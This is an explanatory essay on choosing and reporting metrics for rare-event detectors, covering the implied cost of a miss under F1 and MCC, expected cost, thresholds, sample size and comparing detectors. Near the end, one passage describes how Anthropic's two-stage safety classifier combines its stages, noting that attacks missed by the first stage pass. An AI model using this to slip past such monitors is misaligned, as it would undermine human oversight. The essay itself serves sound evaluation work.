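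F1 equals 2·TP/(TP + FP + P). Holding it fixed at some value F and solving for the false alarms gives

FP = (2/F − 1)·TP − P,

so each extra catch pays for 2/F − 1 false alarms. Starting from Detector A, whose F1 is 0.5, the price is 3.

The number of additional false alarms that MCC allows for each extra catch is not constant. For rare events, MCC is close to the geometric mean of precision and recall, so for small changes this number is about 2/precision − 1. It is 3 at Detector A and rises as precision falls. A detector with C's 95 catches could raise up to 262 false alarms before its MCC dropped below A's, an average of 4.7 additional false alarms for each extra catch.

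| Score | False alarms allowed per extra catch, starting from A | Better of A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | A |
| F1 | 3 | A |
| MCC | 4.7 | C |
| F2 | 9 | C |
| Youden's J, balanced accuracy | 99 | C |

Detector C makes 45 more catches than A and raises 172 more false alarms, or about 3.8 (172/45) per extra catch. Scores that treat a catch as worth fewer than 3.8 false alarms rank A higher, and those that treat it as worth more rank C higher. This explains all the disagreement in the table. The team should prefer C if a miss does more harm than about 3.8 false alarms.

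F1 gives misses and false alarms the same weight in its formula, but it rewards turning a miss into a catch more than removing a false alarm, because the catch also adds a hit. Detector A and the silent detector both make 100 errors, yet their F1 scores are 0.5 and 0. Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, shows that between two systems with the same weighted total of errors, F-scores favor the one that flags more inputs, and calls this an odd thing to reward. The same effect makes F2 harsher on misses than its weights suggest. F2 gives misses four times the weight of false alarms, but starting from Detector A's results, one more catch offsets nine more false alarms.

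The number of false alarms that J treats as equal to one miss depends entirely on prevalence. It is 6.4 for the median defect data set, 100 at the RARE25 ratio and about 50,000 for Axelsson's network. Even explicit weights can obscure this number if they apply to error rates instead of error counts. Kramár and colleagues weighted the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the false-negative rate. If one query in 100,000 were harmful, those weights would still treat one miss as equal to about 10,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic.

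The RARE25 score fixes recall at 90%. It rules out any lower recall, even if that would reduce false alarms, and gives no credit for higher recall.

The same division shows whether a detector is worth having. Finley's 28 hits came with 72 false alarms, so his forecasts were better than none if a missed tornado was worse than about 2.6 false alarms. The winning cancer detector raises about 28 false alarms per correct one, so it is worth using only if a miss is worse than about 28 false alarms. The combination of three runway monitors wrongly rejects about 4.3 more correct answers than the box monitor alone for each extra mistake it catches. Rejecting every image wrongly rejects about 4.6 more correct answers than the combination for each extra mistake caught. So the combination is the best of these options only if a miss is between 4.3 and 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

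These break-even prices also change with prevalence. For two detectors with fixed error rates,

break-even price = [(1 − p)/p] × (difference in FPR) / (difference in recall).

For A and C it is 3.8 at a prevalence of 1%, 0.35 at 10% and 39 at 0.1%.

### Prices as thresholds

If a detector's score is a calibrated probability, meaning that, for example, 20% of the inputs that score 0.2 are abnormal, the right threshold depends only on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose a miss is as bad as m false alarms, and an input has probability s of being abnormal. Measured in false alarms, the expected harm is m·s if the detector stays silent and 1 − s if it raises an alarm. Raising an alarm is therefore better when s is above t = 1/(1 + m). Equivalently, choosing a threshold t means counting a miss as (1 − t)/t false alarms, which is one at a threshold of 0.5 and nine at 0.1.

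| Score to maximize | Best threshold on a calibrated probability | Implied price of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 1 |
| F1 | Half the F1 achieved | 2/F1 − 1 |
| MCC, for rare events | About half the precision achieved | About 2/precision − 1 |
| Youden's J | The prevalence | (1 − p)/p |

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove the rule for F1. The rule for MCC combines two results. In Crall's limit, MCC becomes the square root of precision times recall. Sumpter (2023), in *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure*, shows that precision times recall is highest when the threshold is set where an input's probability of being abnormal is half the precision, and its square root is highest at the same threshold.

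The F1 rule sets the threshold at half the best achievable F1, so the threshold can't exceed 0.5. The worse the detector, the lower its best F1 and the lower the threshold, so a team that tunes a poor detector on F1 will raise alarms on weaker evidence. At the extreme, Lipton and colleagues prove that a detector with no information maximizes its expected F1 by flagging everything, however rare the abnormal inputs are. Similarly, Dang and colleagues found that tuning on F1 produced image monitors that rejected every test image. Lipton's group saw the same effect in software that tags medical articles with 26,853 possible labels. If the software loses the features that predict a rare label, the threshold that maximizes macro-F1 makes it apply that label often.

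The threshold that maximizes F1 also depends on the other inputs in the batch. An input with a 10% chance of being abnormal gets an alarm if it has the highest probability in its batch. In a large batch where all the others have a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the same input gets no alarm. Users of a monitor probably wouldn't want an input's alarm to depend on the rest of its batch in this way.

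### Stating the cost openly

The obvious alternative is to choose the price first. Ferrer recommends the expected cost, which is the average cost of a detector's errors. Measured in false alarms per input, it is

expected cost = m·p·FNR + (1 − p)·FPR.

Ferrer then divides by the cost of the better of two trivial detectors, one that never raises an alarm and one that always does. A normalized cost above 1 means the team would do better without the detector. Here are the normalized costs for the invented example at 1% prevalence.

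| Price of a miss, in false alarms | Detector A | Detector C | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 4.49 | No alarms |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.16 | A |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.27 | C |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.07 | C |
| 5,000 | 25.3 | 2.55 | Flag everything |

Detector A is cheapest at prices from 1 to 3.8, and C is cheapest from 3.8 to about 1,900. C's range is so wide that a team may not need a precise price.

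Like the other scores, expected cost can be calculated with the real stream's prevalence, so a team doesn't have to rebalance its test data. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) warns that rebalancing may alter the data's statistical properties. Accuracy and balanced accuracy are special cases of expected cost, as *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* also points out. The measure is standard in speaker recognition, where the US standards institute NIST uses it in its periodic evaluations, but Ferrer knows of few other fields that have adopted it.

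Medical researchers use a close relative called net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

Net benefit counts catches and subtracts false alarms, weighted according to the threshold t. At t = 0.1, nine false alarms cancel one catch, so C's 95 catches and 222 false alarms give a net benefit of 70 catches per 10,000 inputs, compared with 44 for A. For a given t, net benefit ranks detectors in the same order as expected cost. Ferrer prefers the normalized cost because it has a fixed reference value of 1, although "70 catches out of a possible 100" may be easier to explain to a doctor.

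Conversely, *A framework for binary classification evaluation metrics* (Shirdel, Di Mauro and Liotta, 2026) reduces each common metric, including accuracy, precision, recall and F1, to a single break-even ratio between resources spent and value gained. This lets researchers compare the trade-offs directly.

Practice lags well behind this advice. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, where more than half the papers used it. AUROC was the most common at the third, a health conference.

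### When nobody can name the cost

The main objection to expected cost is that people often can't say how bad a miss is, or don't agree. In prostate cancer screening, a miss can kill, and a false alarm can lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Flores and colleagues note that patients weigh these harms differently. Ferrer advises setting costs together with experts in the task, but that doesn't resolve this kind of disagreement.

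A range of thresholds is often enough, though. Flores and colleagues propose averaging the expected loss over the thresholds that experts consider plausible, such as 5% to 20%, which treat a miss as 19 to 4 times as bad as a false alarm. A and C can be compared without averaging, because C has the lower expected loss over that entire range. The range needs limits, which the ordinary Brier score lacks. That score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1) amounts to an average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with equal weight. Half of that weight falls on thresholds above 0.5, which treat a miss as less serious than a false alarm, and few people who run a monitor for rare faults would accept that.

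Flores and colleagues also separate two kinds of decision. A doctor can act on each image independently, so it makes sense to assign a weight to a miss. An analyst who can open exactly 50 alerts a day has a quota, so opening one alert means leaving another unopened. The team then only needs to know how many real attacks are among the top 50, and the weight of a miss doesn't affect the choice of detector. Precision and recall also rank detectors in the same order when the quota is fixed.

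Other papers still recommend summary scores. *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* (Imani, Joudaki and colleagues, 2026) advises using MCC and F2 as the primary indicators when positives are extremely rare. Both scores take precision into account, which balanced accuracy does not. In an example from Cao and colleagues, balanced accuracy is 0.83 even though three quarters of the alarms are false. But at Detector A, one miss counts as much as 9 false alarms under F2 and about 3 under MCC, so recommending both scores doesn't settle how bad a miss is.

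A summary score is most useful before anyone knows where the detector will run. A developer ranking several candidate models needs a single number, and MCC is a reasonable one when the candidates share a test set. Canay, who proposes a version of MCC for this purpose, considers it less suitable once a deployment has a fixed threshold or explicit error costs.

AUROC is a poor guide to how well a monitor will decide which inputs to flag. In *Revisiting performance metrics for prediction with rare outcomes*, Adhikari, Normand and colleagues (2021) used several algorithms to predict deaths after heart-valve surgery. Accuracy was high, AUROC was moderate and false-positive rates were below 1%, but the models were of little use because they identified fewer than 7% of the patients who died. In simulations, they also found recall that low with an AUROC above 0.90.

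### Thresholds that drift as events get rarer

Nikolopoulos, who wrote *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, objects to the way the best thresholds for F1 and MCC shift as events become rarer. Nikolopoulos argues that an institution can't run a coherent alarm policy on such scores, and proposes scores whose best threshold settles at a moderate value. The main one is

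TPR / (α·FPR + 1 − α),

where α, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the institution minds false alarms.

As abnormal inputs become rarer, an alarm needs stronger evidence, so a threshold on a raw score has to rise even if the relative harm of misses and false alarms stays the same. If a miss is m times as bad as a false alarm and the prevalence is p, an alarm is justified only when the evidence is at least (1 − p)/(p·m) times as likely to come from an abnormal input as from a normal one. For m = 24, that factor is about 4 at a prevalence of 1% and about 417 at 0.01%. A threshold on a calibrated probability stays at 1/(1 + m), because recalibration already accounts for the lower prevalence.

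Nikolopoulos anticipates this objection and replies that in areas such as financial regulation, the cost of a miss grows as events become rarer, roughly in proportion to 1/p. The proposed score does weight misses this way. With α at 0.5 and Detector C's error rates, one miss counts as much as about 107 false alarms at a prevalence of 1%, and as much as over a million at a prevalence of one in a million.

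That is a strong assumption, because it means that missing every event would do the same total harm however few events there were. It could be roughly right when events are rarer because they are more extreme, as a once-in-a-century bank failure does more damage than an ordinary one. It seems wrong for a camera fault that happens less often after a repair, since each fault is as harmful as before. Nikolopoulos's own test on credit defaults gave probability thresholds of 4% to 9%. If the probabilities were calibrated, a 4% threshold treats a missed default as 24 times as harmful as a false alarm, and a 9% threshold treats it as about 10 times as harmful. A lender could have stated that ratio directly.

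### How many abnormal inputs a test needs

In *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) tested whether rarity itself makes performance metrics unreliable. They used records of 3.1 million mental-health visits to simulate data sets of 5,000 to a million visits, with a suicide attempt as the event to predict. About 0.5%, 0.9% or 1.8% of patients in each data set attempted suicide, and they repeated each simulation 2,500 times.

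The reliability of AUROC depended on the number of events and not on their rate. With about 1,000 events, its bias was near zero at all three rates. Recall also depended on the number of events, while the true-negative rate depended on the number of non-events. The published intervals for recall, for a logistic regression that flags the riskiest tenth of visits, show the effect clearly:

| Suicide attempts in the data | Width of the 95% interval at a rate of 0.9% | Width at a rate of 1.8% |
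|---|---|---|
| 92 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| 919 | 0.065 | 0.067 |

Precision, accuracy, F1 and the Brier score also depended partly on the event rate, and among data sets of the same size they tended to be less reliable when the rate was lower. Their bias still shrank towards zero as the number of events grew. Minus and colleagues did not study MCC.

The figure of 1,000 events covers both training and testing, because every score was estimated by cross-validation, so it isn't a minimum for a test set alone. The heart-surgery models show that AUROC may be the wrong metric even when it is estimated accurately.

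Most monitors have far fewer than 1,000 known abnormal inputs. Suppose a detector catches 18 of 20. Its recall is 90%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions, runs from about 70% to 97%, so the detector might miss anywhere from 3 to 30 of every 100 abnormal inputs. (The textbook formula of plus or minus two standard errors would give an upper limit above 100%.)

A test with no false alarms also leaves the false-positive rate uncertain. A detector with false-positive rate f has a (1 − f)^n chance of raising no false alarms on n independent normal inputs. That chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so a clean test on n inputs puts the rate below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. A perfect result on 1,000 normal inputs is therefore compatible with about 3,000 false alarms in a stream of a million. To show that a detector meets Axelsson's target of 1 in 100,000, a team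 would need about 300,000 normal inputs with no false alarms, and more if the inputs come in clusters.

### Comparing two detectors on the same inputs

When two detectors have labeled the same inputs, the inputs that both got right or both got wrong say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. If b is the number of inputs that only the first detector got right and c the number that only the second got right, and the detectors are equally good, the disagreements should split about evenly. The test compares

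(b − c)² / (b + c)

with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, where values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. For small numbers, the exact coin-toss probabilities are better.

Suppose one detector catches 80 of 100 abnormal inputs and another catches 88 of them. If they disagree on ten inputs, split nine to one, the exact p-value is 0.02. If they disagree on 28, split 18 to 10, it is 0.18. The recalls are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell the cases apart if a team publishes only recall.

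Running the test separately on abnormal and normal inputs is best, because pooling all the errors tests for a difference in accuracy, which again counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. For A and C, the totals are enough to show that the differences in recall and false-positive rate are both far too large to be due to chance, however much their alarms overlap. These differences don't show that either detector is better overall, since each does better on one of the two measures.

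For scores such as precision or F1, the usual method is to resample the test inputs many times and compute the difference between the two detectors on each resample. Sumpter did this for two classifiers of mammogram regions that had the same AUROC of 0.92, measuring precision at a threshold where a flagged region and a truly abnormal one are equally likely to have the higher score. One classifier got 0.35, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.45, and the other got 0.49, with an interval of 0.36 to 0.59. Sumpter evaluated both on the same resamples, and the interval for the difference runs from 6 to 21 percentage points. That interval excludes zero, so the test did separate the classifiers even though their individual intervals overlap.

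The break-even ratio between A and C, 3.8, also has a sampling error. Its 95% interval runs from about 3 to a little over 5, depending on how much the two detectors' alarms overlap. The ratios implied by F1 (3) and MCC (4.7) lie inside or at the edge of that interval, so neither score could reliably separate the detectors in the opening example.

### Alarming on either or on both

A team with two detectors can also run both. If it raises an alarm when either detector does, it misses only the abnormal inputs that both miss, but its false-positive rate is at least the higher of the two detectors' rates and at most their sum. If it raises an alarm only when both do, false alarms are limited to the normal inputs that both flag, but the false-negative rate lies between the higher of the two detectors' false-negative rates and their sum.

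How much combining detectors helps depends on whether they make errors on the same inputs. If their errors are independent within each class, the false-negative rates multiply under the "either" rule and the false-positive rates multiply under the "both" rule. If A is C at a stricter threshold, every alarm from A is also an alarm from C, so the "either" rule gives the same alarms as C alone and the "both" rule gives the same alarms as A alone.

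| Rule | Catches and false alarms if independent | Catches and false alarms if A is C at a stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| C alone | 95 and 222 | 95 and 222 |
| Either | 97.5 and 271 | 95 and 222 |
| Both | 47.5 and 1 | 50 and 50 |

If the detectors' errors were independent, requiring both alarms would remove nearly all of A's false alarms and lose only 2.5 of its catches. The "either" rule would add 2.5 catches to C's total, with about 20 more false alarms for each one. Real detectors probably fall somewhere between the two columns, because an odd but harmless input tends to trigger both. A team can find out where its detectors fall by counting the overlaps on its test set.

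Anthropic's two-stage classifier uses the "both" rule, since it refuses a request only if the low-compute first stage and the larger second stage both flag it. The second stage can remove false alarms but can't catch an attack that the first stage missed, which is one reason to set the first threshold low.

### A procedure for choosing and reporting metrics

The steps below start with the decision and end with the summary scores. In the example, a team has tested Detectors A and C at 1% prevalence and plans to run one of them on 10,000 inputs a day.

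1. Define a positive and the unit to count. The team has to decide whether the monitor should find unusual inputs or inputs that cause a failure, and whether 100 alarms about one broken camera count as 100 catches or one. For A and C, each abnormal input counts once.

2. Estimate the prevalence in the real stream. Suppose past records suggest 0.1%, a tenth of the prevalence in the test set. The team would do well to check a second value too, since such estimates are rough.

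3. Set a price, a budget or a required recall. Suppose a false alarm takes five minutes to check, and a miss causes two hours more work than a catch. A miss then costs 24 false alarms. If the team can't agree on a price, it could instead limit alarms to 150 a day, or insist on catching 90% of abnormal inputs.

4. Choose the threshold on separate data. With calibrated probabilities, a price of 24 gives a threshold of 1/25, or 4%. Under a budget, the team would look for the highest recall within the limit, and under a required recall, for the lowest false-positive rate. A and C have fixed thresholds here, so the team can only choose between them.

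5. Convert the test results to the stream's prevalence, and include the option of having no monitor. These are the costs per day, measured in false alarms:

| | 1% abnormal | 0.1% abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 2,400 | 240 |
| Detector A | 1,250 | 170 |
| Detector C | 342 | 236 |

When 1% of inputs are abnormal, C has by far the lowest cost. At 0.1%, A has the lowest cost, and C is hardly better than having no monitor. A also stays within the budget of 150 alarms a day, raising about 55 while C raises 234. Only C meets a required recall of 90%, so a team that sets that requirement would be accepting C's higher cost at 0.1%.

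6. Check whether sampling error could change the choice. At 0.1%, the break-even price between A and C is about 39, with a 95% interval of roughly 28 to 54. The team's price of 24 is below the whole interval, so the choice of A is fairly safe on that count. It is less safe if the prevalence estimate is wrong. A would lose its lead at a prevalence of about 0.16%, so it would be worth collecting more records before deciding.

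7. Report the four counts, the threshold, how the team chose it, and the prevalence in both the test and the stream. For A, the report would give 50 catches, 50 misses, 50 false alarms and 9,850 true negatives. Recall is 50% (95% interval 40% to 60%) and the false-positive rate is 0.51% (0.38% to 0.67%). The expected precision in the stream is 9%. If readers want F1 or MCC as well, the team can add them, stating the prevalence and, for F1, which class it treats as positive.
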